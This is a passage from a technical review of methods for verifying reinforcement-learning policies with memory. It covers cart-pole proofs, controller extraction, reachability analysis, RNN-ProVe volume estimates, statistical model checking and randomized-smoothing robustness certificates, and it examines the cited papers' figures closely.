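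These results need checking. A policy that keeps the pole below 4.5 degrees also keeps it below 9. Yet for the 32-unit policy at 9 degrees, the search ended at step 8, after 7,571 seconds, with no invariant marked in the table. Under the algorithm's rules, a search that ends without an invariant must have found a violation. The 4.5-degree and 9-degree results cannot both be right for the same system unless the table omits a mark.

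The proofs for the two-layer policy raise a different problem. Three of the four come from the search that starts with every conceivable pair, and they end at the first step. At that point the set should still include cart positions out to 4.8 units, which exceed a limit of 1. The implementation may have started with a smaller set. The printed formula also limits the pole's angle in only one direction, so a pole that fell the other way would not violate it.

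The proofs are also about a simplified environment. The real equations of motion contain sines and cosines, which the encoding cannot express, so Hosseini and colleagues replaced them with piecewise-linear approximations, which they note can be as precise as the user likes. Even a precise approximation doesn't guarantee that a proof holds for the real equations, because small errors can build up over a long run. Suppose an engineer proves that the tank is safe forever with an inflow of 1 litre per step, but the true inflow is 1.001. If the tank starts with 3 litres, it overflows at step 1,001.

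A proof about the model does carry over to the real equations if the model allows for the error. With θ in radians, sin θ differs from θ by at most about 0.012 within the cart-pole's range of 24 degrees. The engineer can let the model use any value within 0.013 of θ in place of sin θ. The model then includes every run of the real equations, along with some runs that cannot occur.

### Verifying a simpler copy of the policy

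The exact encoding works only for piecewise-linear networks and environments, which rules out LSTMs unless they are approximated too. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) avoids this problem by extracting a finite-state controller from the network. The controller has a fixed number of memory nodes and two tables. One gives the probability of each action for the current node and observation, and the other gives the next node.

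To build it, they insert a small network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1, so there are at most 3^B different memories. They then run the modified policy in simulation and record which memory follows each combination of memory, action and observation.

The environment model has finitely many states and a known probability for every transition. Together with the controller, it forms a Markov chain whose states each pair a memory node with an environment state. A probabilistic model checker can then compute the probability that a run satisfies a temporal-logic formula, usually by solving a system of linear equations. Marzari and colleagues class this approach as step-wise in their table, but it analyses whole runs.

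If the probability is too low, the tool identifies the pairs of memory node and environment state that contribute to the failure. Carr and colleagues then measure how random the controller's actions are at those pairs. Nearly random actions suggest that the network has not learned what to do there, so they retrain it on more examples that start from those states. If the actions are consistent but wrong, they extract a new controller with more memory.

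In the worked example, an agent starts in one of three states that look identical and has to reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.9. A controller with one memory node that always moves up succeeds from only one of the three states, so its probability of success is 1/3. Because its actions are not random, the procedure adds a second node. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement. The largest navigation task in the 2020 experiments had 160,000 states. A controller with nine nodes had a 0.98 probability of reaching the target while avoiding the obstacles, and the whole procedure took about 8,200 seconds.

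This verdict applies to the controller, not the network it came from. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, acknowledge that the guarantees "do not directly carry over to the RNN-based policy". In the corridor example, suppose someone extracts a controller with two nodes, "left" and "right", from the agent whose memory leaks. The controller behaves like the agent that rounds its memory after every step, so a model checker would verify it for a corridor of 20 steps, even though the leaky network can fail there.

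The simple remedy is to deploy the controller and discard the network. The verification result then applies to the system in use, to the extent that the environment model is accurate. An engineer who wants to keep the network would need a separate proof that the network and the controller choose the same actions on every history that can occur. That proof would again have to cover whole runs of a recurrent policy. Comparing the two on simulated runs would be easier but would leave rare histories untested.

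### Tracking the set of reachable states

In a related approach, control engineers compute which states a system can reach. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and Sun, 2021) applies this to systems with neural-network controllers. Its main method works forward from a set of initial states, using linear programming to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach after each step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps computed.

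Linear bounds can be much tighter than boxes here because they preserve part of the relation between state and action. For example, a system x′ = x + u might have the controller u = −x/2 and start with x between −1 and 1. Bounding x and u separately puts x′ between −1.5 and 1.5, and after three steps the bounds grow to about ±3.4. Treating u as a function of x gives x′ = x/2, so after three steps x lies between −0.125 and 0.125. Real networks are not linear, so linear bounds on them are still somewhat loose, and Marzari and colleagues note that this looseness grows with the number of steps.

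Their survey also lists this method as earlier work on recurrent policies. To apply it to a recurrent policy, the engineer has to track the hidden state and how it relates to the physical state, as with the tank.

Reachability analysis can also work backward, from the unsafe states to all the states that could lead to them, so one analysis covers every possible starting point. This is harder for neural networks, as *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) explains, because the available tools pass sets through a network from input to output. Running a ReLU network in reverse is difficult because a ReLU output of 0 could have come from any input that is zero or negative.

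### When the model is wrong

All these methods depend on a model of the environment, so a proof based on a wrong model gives little assurance about the deployed agent. Marzari and colleagues point out that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real systems face disturbances and change over time. They ask whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the closed loop, or to a set of possible environments.

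The main reply is to use a non-deterministic model, which amounts to choosing the last of these. Suppose the engineer knows only that the tank's inflow is between 0.9 and 1.1 litres per step. If the model allows any value in this range at every step, a proof covers every sequence of such values, including a constant 1.1 and a slow drift, so the engineer does not have to know which one will occur.

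The wider model also changes which agents pass. The agent that counts steps is safe when the inflow is exactly 1 litre per step, but it now correctly fails because the wider model includes runs in which the tank overflows. A second agent has a level sensor and drains 3 litres whenever the level is at least 4. From a level below 4, the next level is at most 5.1. From a level between 4 and 5.1, the next level is between 1.9 and 3.2. Levels from 1.9 to 5.1 therefore form an invariant, and this agent is safe for every inflow in the model's range. Both agents would have passed under the exact model.

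The engineer still has to justify the range of inflows. A physical limit, such as the capacity of the inlet pipe, is better evidence than the largest inflow recorded in a month of tests. No range of inflows covers a blocked drain, which the engineer has to think of and model separately. If the deployed system can measure the inflow, it can at least raise an alarm when a value falls outside the range, because the proof no longer applies from then on.

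Widening the range also adds runs that may never occur. If the inflow is unknown but constant, a model that lets it change at every step includes many impossible runs. The engineer can exclude these by making the inflow part of the state x, with the rule that it never changes. Other impossible runs are harder to exclude. A model that allows the strongest gust of wind at every step also allows a thousand such gusts in a row, and an agent that crashes only in that case fails verification, just like one that crashes on most calm days.

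## Objectives that measure how often histories lead to failure

A proof about all runs can only separate agents that can fail from agents that cannot. An agent that crashes only after a thousand strong gusts in a row gets the same verdict as one that crashes on most calm days. To tell them apart, an engineer needs to know how often runs fail, so the model must include the probabilities of events as well as which events are possible.

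### The corridor with probabilities

In the corridor with the leaky memory, sensor errors can reverse the turn from n = 11 steps. Suppose that each error is equally likely to take any value between −0.05 and 0.05, independently of the others. A single error then has a variance of 0.1²/12 ≈ 0.00083. Its effect shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each later step, so its variance shrinks by 0.81. After a left cue, the memory at the junction has

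mean 0.9^n and variance 0.00083 × (1 − 0.81^n)/0.19.

A sum of many small independent errors is roughly normal. At n = 15 the mean is 0.206 and the standard deviation is 0.065, so a wrong turn needs a deviation of about 3.2 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.07%.

| Steps n | Single-transition check | Wrong turn possible | Probability of a wrong turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | passes | no | 0 |
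| 15 | passes | yes | 0.07% |
| 20 | passes | yes | 3.2% |
| 28 | passes | yes | 21% |
| 29 | fails | yes | 24% |

The normal approximation overstates the smallest probabilities because bounded errors have thinner tails. The corrected probability is about 0.04% at n = 15. At n = 11, nearly every error has to be close to −0.05, and the exact probability is about one in 90 billion.

Neither verdict tracks how often runs go wrong. A proof over whole runs fails at n = 11, where nobody would ever see a wrong turn. The single-transition check still passes at n = 28, where one run in five goes wrong and twenty trial runs would reveal the problem with 99% probability.

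The failure rate depends heavily on the assumption that sensor errors are independent. Suppose instead that the sensor has a random offset, again uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, that stays fixed throughout each run. Each reading is as reliable as before, but the errors no longer cancel. At n = 15, the agent turns the wrong way in 24% of runs.

### From a rate per step to a rate per run

Many tools report how often single decisions go wrong. If an agent makes a serious mistake at 0.1% of its steps and the steps are independent, its probability of completing 1,000 steps without one is 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37. About 63% of 1,000-step runs therefore contain at least one serious mistake. Reducing that share to 1% would require a mistake rate of about 0.001% per step.

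If the steps are not independent, the mistake rate per step is a poor guide to how many runs contain a mistake. In runs of 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.1% per step could mean that 0.1% of runs go wrong at every step, or that every run contains exactly one mistake. An agent with memory is likely to make its mistakes in clusters, since a wrong memory can persist for many steps.

Mistakes also change which situations the agent meets next. The classic result on this comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the copy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. If mistakes didn't affect later situations, the copy would make Tε of them in T steps on average. But a mistake can lead to a situation that the expert never met, where the recordings don't show what to do. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient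 Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that if the loss at each step is at most 1, the copy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The copy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it pays 1 at that step and at every later one, or T − t + 1 in total. The expected cost is therefore

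Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1),

which is at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the sum is 4.9, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no consequences. With T = 200 it is 18.8, nearly four times as much.

The expected number of mistakes can grow quadratically with the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from sequence prediction and gives a formula for the expected number. The formula fits a system that carries one bit from step to step and copies it wrongly with probability ε. After one copying error, every output is wrong until a second error restores the bit. Over 100 steps at ε = 0.1%, the formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong outputs.

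Ross and colleagues also show that the extra cost is at most uTε if ε is the error rate in the situations that the copy itself meets. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. On a wide road u is small, because the expert steers back to the middle. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

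Later work found both milder and harsher cases. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies how many demonstrations a copy needs. The guaranteed error grows only linearly with T if the expert is deterministic, the same network acts at every step, and training uses the logarithmic loss. If the total reward also has a fixed range regardless of the run's length, the guaranteed error does not grow with T at all. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the copies worse. These results are about training, however, and Foster and colleagues agree that the bound on total cost for a given ε cannot be improved in general, even in environments with three states. An engineer who has only measured ε therefore can't rule out quadratic growth.

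With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the growth can be exponential. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for cases where the expert and its copy are both smooth and deterministic, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two environments, each with its own expert, that both fit the recordings. Imitating one expert in the other's environment makes the system unstable. The result has exceptions, including when the expert data cover a wide enough range of states. In the paper's simulations, policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time accumulated less error than a standard copy.

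So no fixed formula converts a rate per decision into a rate per run, and a rate measured on one set of histories may not apply to the histories the agent produces. Both points matter for the main attempt to quantify the behaviour of recurrent policies.

### RNN-ProVe and the volume objective

RNN-ProVe (Marzari and Marchesini, May 2026) estimates the volume of feasible hidden states that lead to a violation, as a share of H, the whole range of hidden values. Because the feasible set can have zero volume, a useful estimate must also count the neighbourhoods of feasible states.

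Computing the volume exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above 0 means that one does. Marzari and Marchesini's proof relies on earlier work showing that measuring the inputs on which a feed-forward network breaks a property includes counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula.

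The volume of inputs that violate a property can encode the number of solutions to a logical formula. For a formula with three variables, the network has three inputs between 0 and 1. Its first layers map every input of at most 1/4 to 0 and every input of at least 3/4 to 1. The remaining layers report a violation exactly when the three results are all 0 or 1 and satisfy the formula. Each satisfying assignment then corresponds to a cube of violating inputs at one corner of the input space, with sides of 1/4 and a volume of 1/64. The formula "p or q or not r" holds for seven of the eight assignments, so the violating volume is 7/64. Multiplying that volume by 64 gives the number of solutions.

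An approximate answer is much easier to get than an exact one. If the engineer accepts an error of one percentage point, random sampling is enough, whatever the size of the network. But the approximate and exact answers differ most when failures are rare. If a formula has 40 variables and a single solution, for example, an estimate of 0% is correct to within any practical margin but misses the only violation.

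### Sampling hidden states that look feasible

RNN-ProVe works in five steps:

1. While the agent trains, record pairs (s, h) of an environment state and the agent's hidden state there.
2. Train a classifier C(s, h) to predict whether the agent can have hidden state h in state s.
3. For a state s of interest, draw hidden states uniformly from H and discard those that the classifier rejects.
4. Give the policy each remaining hidden state together with the observation for s, and check whether it chooses the forbidden action.
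5. Report violations as a share of the accepted hidden states.

The classifier in the experiments is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Marzari and Marchesini train it on 80% of the data and measure its error on the rest. The recorded pairs are all examples of feasible states, but training a classifier also requires infeasible examples, and the paper does not explain where these come from.

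The guarantee uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent samples of a quantity between 0 and 1, the average misses the true mean by ε or more with a probability of at most 2exp(−2nε²). If the engineer accepts a probability δ of such a miss, the number of samples has to satisfy

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

This formula does not depend on the size of the hidden state, which is the method's main advantage. However, halving the margin ε requires four times as many samples.

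The total margin has three parts: the classifier's measured error, the uncertainty in that measurement, and the sampling error in the violation rate. In the paper's worked example, an engineer wants a margin of 5% with 99.9% confidence, and the classifier has a measured error of 1%. The other two parts get 2% each. The permitted failure probability of 0.1% also splits in two, so δ = 0.0005 for each part. The required number of samples is

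ln(4000)/(2 × 0.02²) ≈ 10,368,

once to validate the classifier and once to estimate the violations. The paper prints ln(2000) in this expression, which would give about 9,501. Its stated result, 10,362, is close to the correct value, so the slip has no practical effect.

### What the experiments found

The navigation policies have recurrent layers of 4, 8 and 12 units for the 4×4, 8×8 and 16×16 grids. Marzari and Marchesini compared RNN-ProVe with uniform sampling that skips the classifier and with an exact volume computation based on an existing verifier. The table shows the results for a million draws.

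| Grid | Uniform sampling | Exact computation | RNN-ProVe | Margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 23.87% | 1.44% | 1.42% | 1.0% |
| 8×8 | 21.24% | 13.01% | 13.37% | 1.05% |
| 16×16 | 4.94% | timeout after 45 minutes | 0.79% | 2.61% |

On the 4×4 grid, the exact computation used an exact feasibility test, so the close agreement supports the whole method, including the classifier. On the 8×8 grid, both methods used the same learned classifier, so if the classifier accepted the wrong hidden states, both results would be wrong in the same way. That comparison therefore tests only the sampling. The 16×16 grid has no result to compare with.

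The exact computation took 223 seconds on the smallest grid and 1,051 seconds on the middle one. RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds on each, which can't include training the classifier. A map of the 8×8 grid shows the cells where violations are concentrated, which an engineer could use to identify where the agent needs more training.

For the 16×16 grid, the paper reports violation rates "below 1%" under its guarantees. The estimate is 0.79%, but the margin is 2.61 points, so the certificate rules out only rates above 3.4%. More draws would not lower this bound much, because 1.64 points of the margin come from the classifier's error rate.

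### What the percentage measures

Marzari and Marchesini describe the relative volume as the probability that the policy exhibits the undesired behaviour. This rate is faithful only if it is meaningful in deployment, and there are several reasons to doubt that it is.

The definition uses a share of H, but the reported figures are shares of the accepted hidden states. These are more useful, but the error margin does not bound the error in them. If the classifier misjudges 1.64% of uniform draws on the 16×16 grid, or 16,400 out of a million, a share of all draws can change by at most 1.64 points. But the classifier accepted only 127,015 states, of which about 1,000 led to violations. If all 16,400 errors were feasible states that it wrongly rejected, and all led to violations, the true share would be about 12%. This worst case is unlikely, but a guarantee with a stated margin has to cover it.

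The 1.64% also has to hold for the uniform draws the method uses. The classifier's held-out data come from the same collection as its training data, and recorded hidden states cluster where the agent goes, while uniform draws fall everywhere in H. A classifier can be very accurate on states from real runs and still be poor at rejecting random vectors just outside that cluster. To justify the margin, the engineer would have to measure the error on uniform draws with known labels, and nobody has those labels outside tiny environments.

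Even with a perfect classifier, the method would count every accepted hidden state equally, although the agent doesn't reach them equally often. In the 15-step corridor, the feasible memories after a left cue run from −0.191 to 0.603. The agent turns the wrong way when its memory is negative, which covers 24% of this range, but with independent errors this happens in fewer than 0.1% of runs. At n = 11, the share is 4% and the probability is one in 90 billion. The share equals the probability if the sensor has one constant offset per run, because the memory is then spread evenly over its range. The volume is therefore a probability under some distribution of histories, but not necessarily the one in deployment.

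Counting the states where a policy errs can also understate how often it fails. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes a policy that copies an expert in every state of a grid game except one, where it steps into a hole. The policy always fails if every run passes through that state.

The difference between training and deployment histories adds to the mismatch. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their certificates depend on how well the training data cover the feasible histories, but they argue that data-driven methods can't avoid this dependence and that their error bounds account for it. The first point is fair, but the second isn't quite right, because a history that nobody recorded is also missing from the held-out data and so can't raise the measured error. Their better evidence is the 4×4 grid, where the learned and exact feasibility tests gave nearly the same result.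 However, a grid that small is easy to explore fully, so the result may not carry over to larger environments.

They note that the method also handles only discrete states, observations and actions, and they suggest dividing continuous ones into a finite number of cells. It needs many samples when violations are very rare, so they recommend listing all feasible histories when the problem is small enough. They attribute the large number of samples to the difficulty of the counting problem, not to a weakness of the method. But much of it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how little rare events vary from sample to sample. With this inequality, estimating a rate to within 0.01 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 184 million samples. An engineer who sees no failures and only needs to show that the rate is below 0.01% can do it with about 30,000.

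### Running the policy and counting failures

That smaller number comes from a simpler method, statistical model checking. The engineer runs the policy in a simulator many times, checks each run against the requirement, and counts the failures. Mazouni and colleagues describe this method as a way to deal with the enormous number of states that exact model checking has to handle. They also discuss Deep Statistical Model Checking, a version for neural networks in which a formal model of the task supplies the transitions and the network chooses the actions.

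The method treats the policy as a black box, so the policy's memory causes no difficulty. Simulated runs contain only hidden states that are feasible in the simulator, at the frequencies the simulator produces. The engineer doesn't need a classifier, and the result is a failure rate per run.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give the exact bound. After k failures in n runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is the largest q for which k or fewer failures would still occur with probability at least δ. With no failures, this means solving (1 − q)^n = δ. For q = 0.01% and δ = 5%,

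n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the agent fails in less than 0.01% of runs. If one run fails, the same conclusion requires about 47,000 runs. These numbers do not depend on the length of a run, the size of the network or the complexity of the environment.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) warn in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that many statistical model checking tools use unsound methods, which give wrong results more often than their stated error rate. One example is the textbook confidence interval based on the normal distribution. After 100 runs without a failure, this interval has a width of 0, which implies that the agent never fails, whereas the exact bound allows a failure probability of up to 3%.

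Choosing among policies also weakens the guarantee. An engineer who tests ten policies and deploys the best one has had ten chances to get a lucky result. Vincent and colleagues show that the bounds need a correction for this. The simplest correction divides δ by ten, so each policy needs about 53,000 failure-free runs.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent, so cutting one long run into a thousand pieces does not give a thousand samples. It also assumes that the simulator produces runs with the same probabilities as the real environment. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption never holds exactly, and they derive wider bounds for a stated amount of mismatch. Even a small mismatch matters when the target failure rate is small. If simulated and real failure probabilities can differ by 0.1 percentage points, a bound of 0.01% in the simulator becomes 0.11% in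 reality, and further simulation can't reduce it below 0.1%. Testing on the physical robot avoids the mismatch, but 30,000 runs that may end in a collision are rarely practical.

### Choosing between them

To estimate how often an agent will fail, counting failed runs is the better method whenever a credible simulator exists. Marzari and Marchesini already need an environment to train the agent and record its hidden states, and in most cases the same environment could produce test runs. Their experiments do not compare their method with counting failed runs. They argue that standard evaluations miss the violations they found, but the evaluations they have in mind report average reward rather than the number of collisions.

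RNN-ProVe is more useful for situations that runs seldom reach. If an agent enters a certain cell in one run out of 10,000, then 30,000 runs contain about three visits to the cell, too few to reveal much about how the agent behaves there. RNN-ProVe can check thousands of hidden states for that cell in a fraction of a second. This is valuable if the engineer expects the deployed robot to end up there more often than the simulated one, for instance because its wheels slip. The result is best read as a measure of how sensitive the policy is in that cell. For a small discrete environment, listing all the feasible histories is better than either method, as the exact 4×4 result shows.

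Sampling becomes impractical when even very rare failures matter. A fleet that completes a million runs a day at a failure rate of 0.01% has 100 failures a day. To show a rate below one in a billion, an engineer would need about three billion failure-free runs and a simulator accurate to that level. A proof over whole runs doesn't require these samples, but it holds only if its model is right. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long horizons as an open challenge, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overstate them. Simulated runs also have to end, so an engineer can use runs of 10,000 steps to estimate how often an agent fails within that period, but not after it without further assumptions.

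### Teams of agents

In a team, a violation by any one agent counts as a violation by the team. Marzari and Marchesini compute the violating volume separately for each agent, which lets them check the agents in parallel, and report the largest volume.

The maximum of the agents' violation rates is only a lower bound on the team's rate, because the team violates the requirement whenever any agent does. Suppose two agents each violate it at 1.7% of moments. The team's rate is 1.7% if their violations always coincide, 3.4% if they never do, and just under 3.4% if they are independent. The gap can grow with the size of the team. Twenty independent agents at 1.7% each would give a team rate of 29%.

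In the experiments, two agents had to push a large box to a goal. The box moves only if both push at the same time, so the requirement was that both agents push when they stand in front of it. With a million draws, the reported violation rates were 1.18% on a 10×10 grid and 1.73% on a 20×20 grid. The second has a margin of 2.12 percentage points, so even if the certificate holds, each agent's rate could be as high as 3.85%. Adding the two agents' limits gives 7.7% for the team. Such a sum is a safe upper bound as long as every team failure includes a violation by at least one agent.

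Some team failures involve no forbidden action by any single agent. Suppose two robots must not be in a narrow passage together, but either may enter alone. Checked separately, each has a failure rate of 0, so the sum is also 0. If each robot enters half the time, they meet in the passage 25% of the time when they enter independently, never when they have learned to take turns, and 50% of the time when they move in step. These rates differ only because of how the robots' memories relate to each other, which separate checks leave out. Marzari and colleagues ask how verification should account for coordination that agents encode in their hidden states. Simulating the whole team accounts for it in the failure rate, because each run contains the combinations of memories that occur together. The engineer counts a failure whenever both robots are in the passage, without having to decide which was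 at fault.

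## Disturbances that depend on the past

A failure rate from simulated runs holds only for disturbances that follow the simulator's probabilities, and an attacker will not keep to those. An attacker can see how earlier disturbances affected the agent and choose the next one accordingly. Researchers call such an attacker an adaptive adversary. Natural disturbances can also depend on what the agent has done. In one version of the corridor, for instance, the nearer wall shifted the reading towards whichever side the agent had chosen. A guarantee against every adaptive adversary covers these cases too, as long as the disturbances stay within the assumed size.

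### Why robustness at each step is not enough

Suppose a robot crosses a bridge whose edges are 1.5 metres from the centre line. A gust pushes it 1 metre left or right with equal probability. The robot then reads its position, which is positive on the right, and moves 1 metre left if the reading is positive or 1 metre right if it is negative. An adversary can change the reading by up to 2 metres.

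An adversary that chooses before the gust can make the robot fall in half of all runs. If it adds 2 metres to the position reading, a robot at −1 reads 1 and steps off the left edge, but a robot at 1 reads 3 and returns safely to the centre. An adversary that chooses after the gust can add or subtract 2 metres depending on where the robot is, so the robot falls every time. Testing with disturbances chosen in advance would therefore give half the true failure rate.

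For an agent without memory, a separate proof for each observation is enough if it succeeds at every step. But Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that if the proof fails at even one step, the guarantee on total reward becomes vacuous or impractical to compute. The adversary can concentrate its disturbances on that step, and the changed action can lead to observations that nobody checked. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move matters far more when the ball is close to the paddle. Their test attack exploits this by disturbing an observation only when the estimated loss from a wrong action exceeds a threshold.

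### Smoothing a classifier

Kumar and colleagues start from randomised smoothing, a method for image classifiers. The user adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on many noisy copies, and takes the most frequent answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard certificate for this in 2019. Suppose the network returns "cat" with probability p on noisy copies of an image, and an attacker may change the image by at most B, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The network then still returns "cat" with probability at least

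Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645, so "cat" keeps its majority as long as B is less than 1.645σ.

The proof doesn't use the network's weights. The attack shifts the cloud of noisy images by B without changing its shape. The network returns "cat" on some unknown set of images that holds a share p of the original cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, the set whose share falls most under this shift is everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the old centre and σΦ⁻¹(p) − B ahead of the new one. Dividing the second distance by σ gives the formula.

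### What fails in a run, and what survives

An agent can use the same method by adding fresh noise to every observation. However, the static proof does not apply to a whole run treated as one long input, because the attack can do more than shift the cloud of noise. Suppose a run has two steps with one reading each. The adversary leaves the first reading alone, then raises the second by B if the first noise value was positive and lowers it by B if it was negative. Plotted against each other, the total errors (noise plus attack) in the two readings form a cloud split down the middle, with one half moved up and the other down, which no shift of the original cloud can produce.

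Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula still holds. Their adversary knows all earlier states, actions, observations and noise values, as well as the current observation, but not the noise that the agent is about to add. It can divide its budget B among the steps in any way, as long as the squares of its changes sum to at most B². Let p be the probability that a run without an attack meets some requirement, such as a total reward above a threshold. Under any such attack, this probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

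The proof first shows that only deterministic adversaries need to be considered. An adversary that acts at random is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of those does at least as much damage as the average. The main step, the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma, then compares every deterministic adversary with one that adds B to a single number in the first observation and does nothing afterwards. No adaptive adversary can push the probability below the worst case for this simple one. Because only one number is disturbed, the clean and attacked distributions are again shifted copies of one Gaussian, and the static formula applies.

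A shorter argument, different from theirs, shows why clever timing does not help. Let ε_t be the disturbance that the adversary chooses after the history up to step t, and η_t the total error the agent receives. For an adversary that always spends its full budget, the Neyman–Pearson comparison depends only on the score

S = ε_1·η_1 + ε_2·η_2 + … + ε_T·η_T.

If the adversary computes its disturbances but doesn't apply them, each term is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²|ε_t|², whatever happened before. The adversary decides how to divide the variance among the steps, but the total is always σ²B², so S is normal with that variance. If the adversary does apply them, S is still normal with the same variance, but its mean becomes B², a shift of B/σ standard deviations. This holds even though the errors themselves may no longer be jointly Gaussian.

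Kumar and colleagues show that the bound is tight by constructing an environment and a policy for which it is exact. In less extreme environments, the agent may have many chances to recover from a bad first observation, so the loss can be much smaller than the bound.

The theorem also allows the agent and environment to depend on the whole history, so it covers recurrent policies. In several experiments, agents chose their actions from the last five observations. The adversary could disturb each observation only once, when it arrived, and the agent then kept the disturbed version in memory.

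### How the guarantee shrinks

Suppose the smoothed agent succeeds in 95% of runs without an attack, and the adversary changes each observation by 0.1σ. After k steps, the adversary has used 0.1σ√k of its budget.

| Disturbed steps | B/σ | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 94% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 100 | 1 | 74% |
| 400 | 2 | 36% |

If each of a hundred disturbances alone would lower the guarantee by about one percentage point, together they lower it by 21. This is still far better than applying the one-step bound a hundred times, which would subtract 10 from Φ⁻¹(p), 0.1 each time, and leave practically no guarantee.

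Kumar and colleagues estimated p by running each smoothed agent 10,000 times without an attack and using a 95% confidence bound. When the total reward could take many values, they applied the formula at each threshold and combined the results into a bound on the expected reward.

Kumar and colleagues tested two control tasks, CartPole and Mountain Car, and two Atari games, Pong and Freeway. In CartPole and a one-round version of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward under any attack was higher than the reward an unprotected agent earned under their test attack. They report that the certificates do not scale with the length of a full game. Smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak.

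### Stable actions or a guaranteed reward

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) has two separate objectives. One is to show that the agent's action at a given state stays the same under every small disturbance. The other is to find a lower bound on the total reward of a disturbed run. The paper studies agents that score each action by its value, an estimate of the future reward.

For the first objective, the agent averages each value over many noisy copies of the observation before choosing. Let q_1 and q_2 be the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The action cannot change under any disturbance smaller than

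r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q_1) − Φ⁻¹(q_2)).

With q_1 = 0.7 and q_2 = 0.5, this certified radius is 0.26σ. More noise makes the averages less sensitive to disturbances, but it also tends to bring q_1 and q_2 closer together, so the best σ depends on the task. The radius measures only how stable a decision is, so an agent that is confidently wrong can have a large radius.

Wu and colleagues give three bounds on the total reward. Two of them cover an agent that adds noise once per step and acts on the result. With disturbances of 0.1σ at each of 100 steps, their bound on the mean allows the expected reward to fall by 80% of its possible range. An agent that wins 95% of games would have a guaranteed win rate of only 15%, compared with 74% in the table above. Their percentile bound is tighter. It guarantees that the median reward under the same attack is at least as high as the 16th percentile of the reward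 without an attack.

Both bounds are defined for a fixed vector of disturbances, so the definitions alone don't cover an adversary that reacts to the noise. For the percentile bound, Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same formula for adaptive adversaries.

The third bound, which covers the agent that averages its values, comes from a search. At each state, the certified radii show which actions a disturbance of a given size could cause. The search follows all of them and reports the lowest total reward on any branch. Because the search covers every choice the adversary could make, the bound also holds against adaptive adversaries. However, it requires a deterministic environment, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million branches, although pruning and reusing earlier results can reduce the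 work.

Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods in Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a driving simulator. RadialRL had the strongest certificates in Freeway, and a version of SA-MDP had the strongest in Pong. The search bound often equalled the reward under a real attack in Freeway, but in Pong it was above zero only for small amounts of noise and small disturbances. Some agents that earned the same reward under attack had very different certificates, so a test attack alone would not have separated them.

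### The agent that the certificate covers

All of these guarantees apply only to the smoothed agent. If an engineer certifies an agent with noise and then deploys it without noise, the guarantees don't cover the deployed agent. But the engineer has a reason to remove the noise, because it makes the agent worse at its task.

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, try to reduce this drawback through training. They train two networks under noise. A reference network learns the task in the usual way, while the primary network imitates its choices and is penalized when its two highest action values are too close together. Adding this penalty directly to ordinary training made the network overestimate its values. They then certify the primary network with Kumar and colleagues' method, so the certificate holds whether or not the training worked as intended.

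The largest gain was in CartPole with five-frame observations and σ = 0.4, where the guaranteed reward doubled for budgets between 0.2 and 1; gains in Atari games were smaller. Training took about twice as long in most environments, for example 28 GPU-hours instead of 13 for Pong. The smoothed agent still has to add noise in deployment for the certificate to apply.

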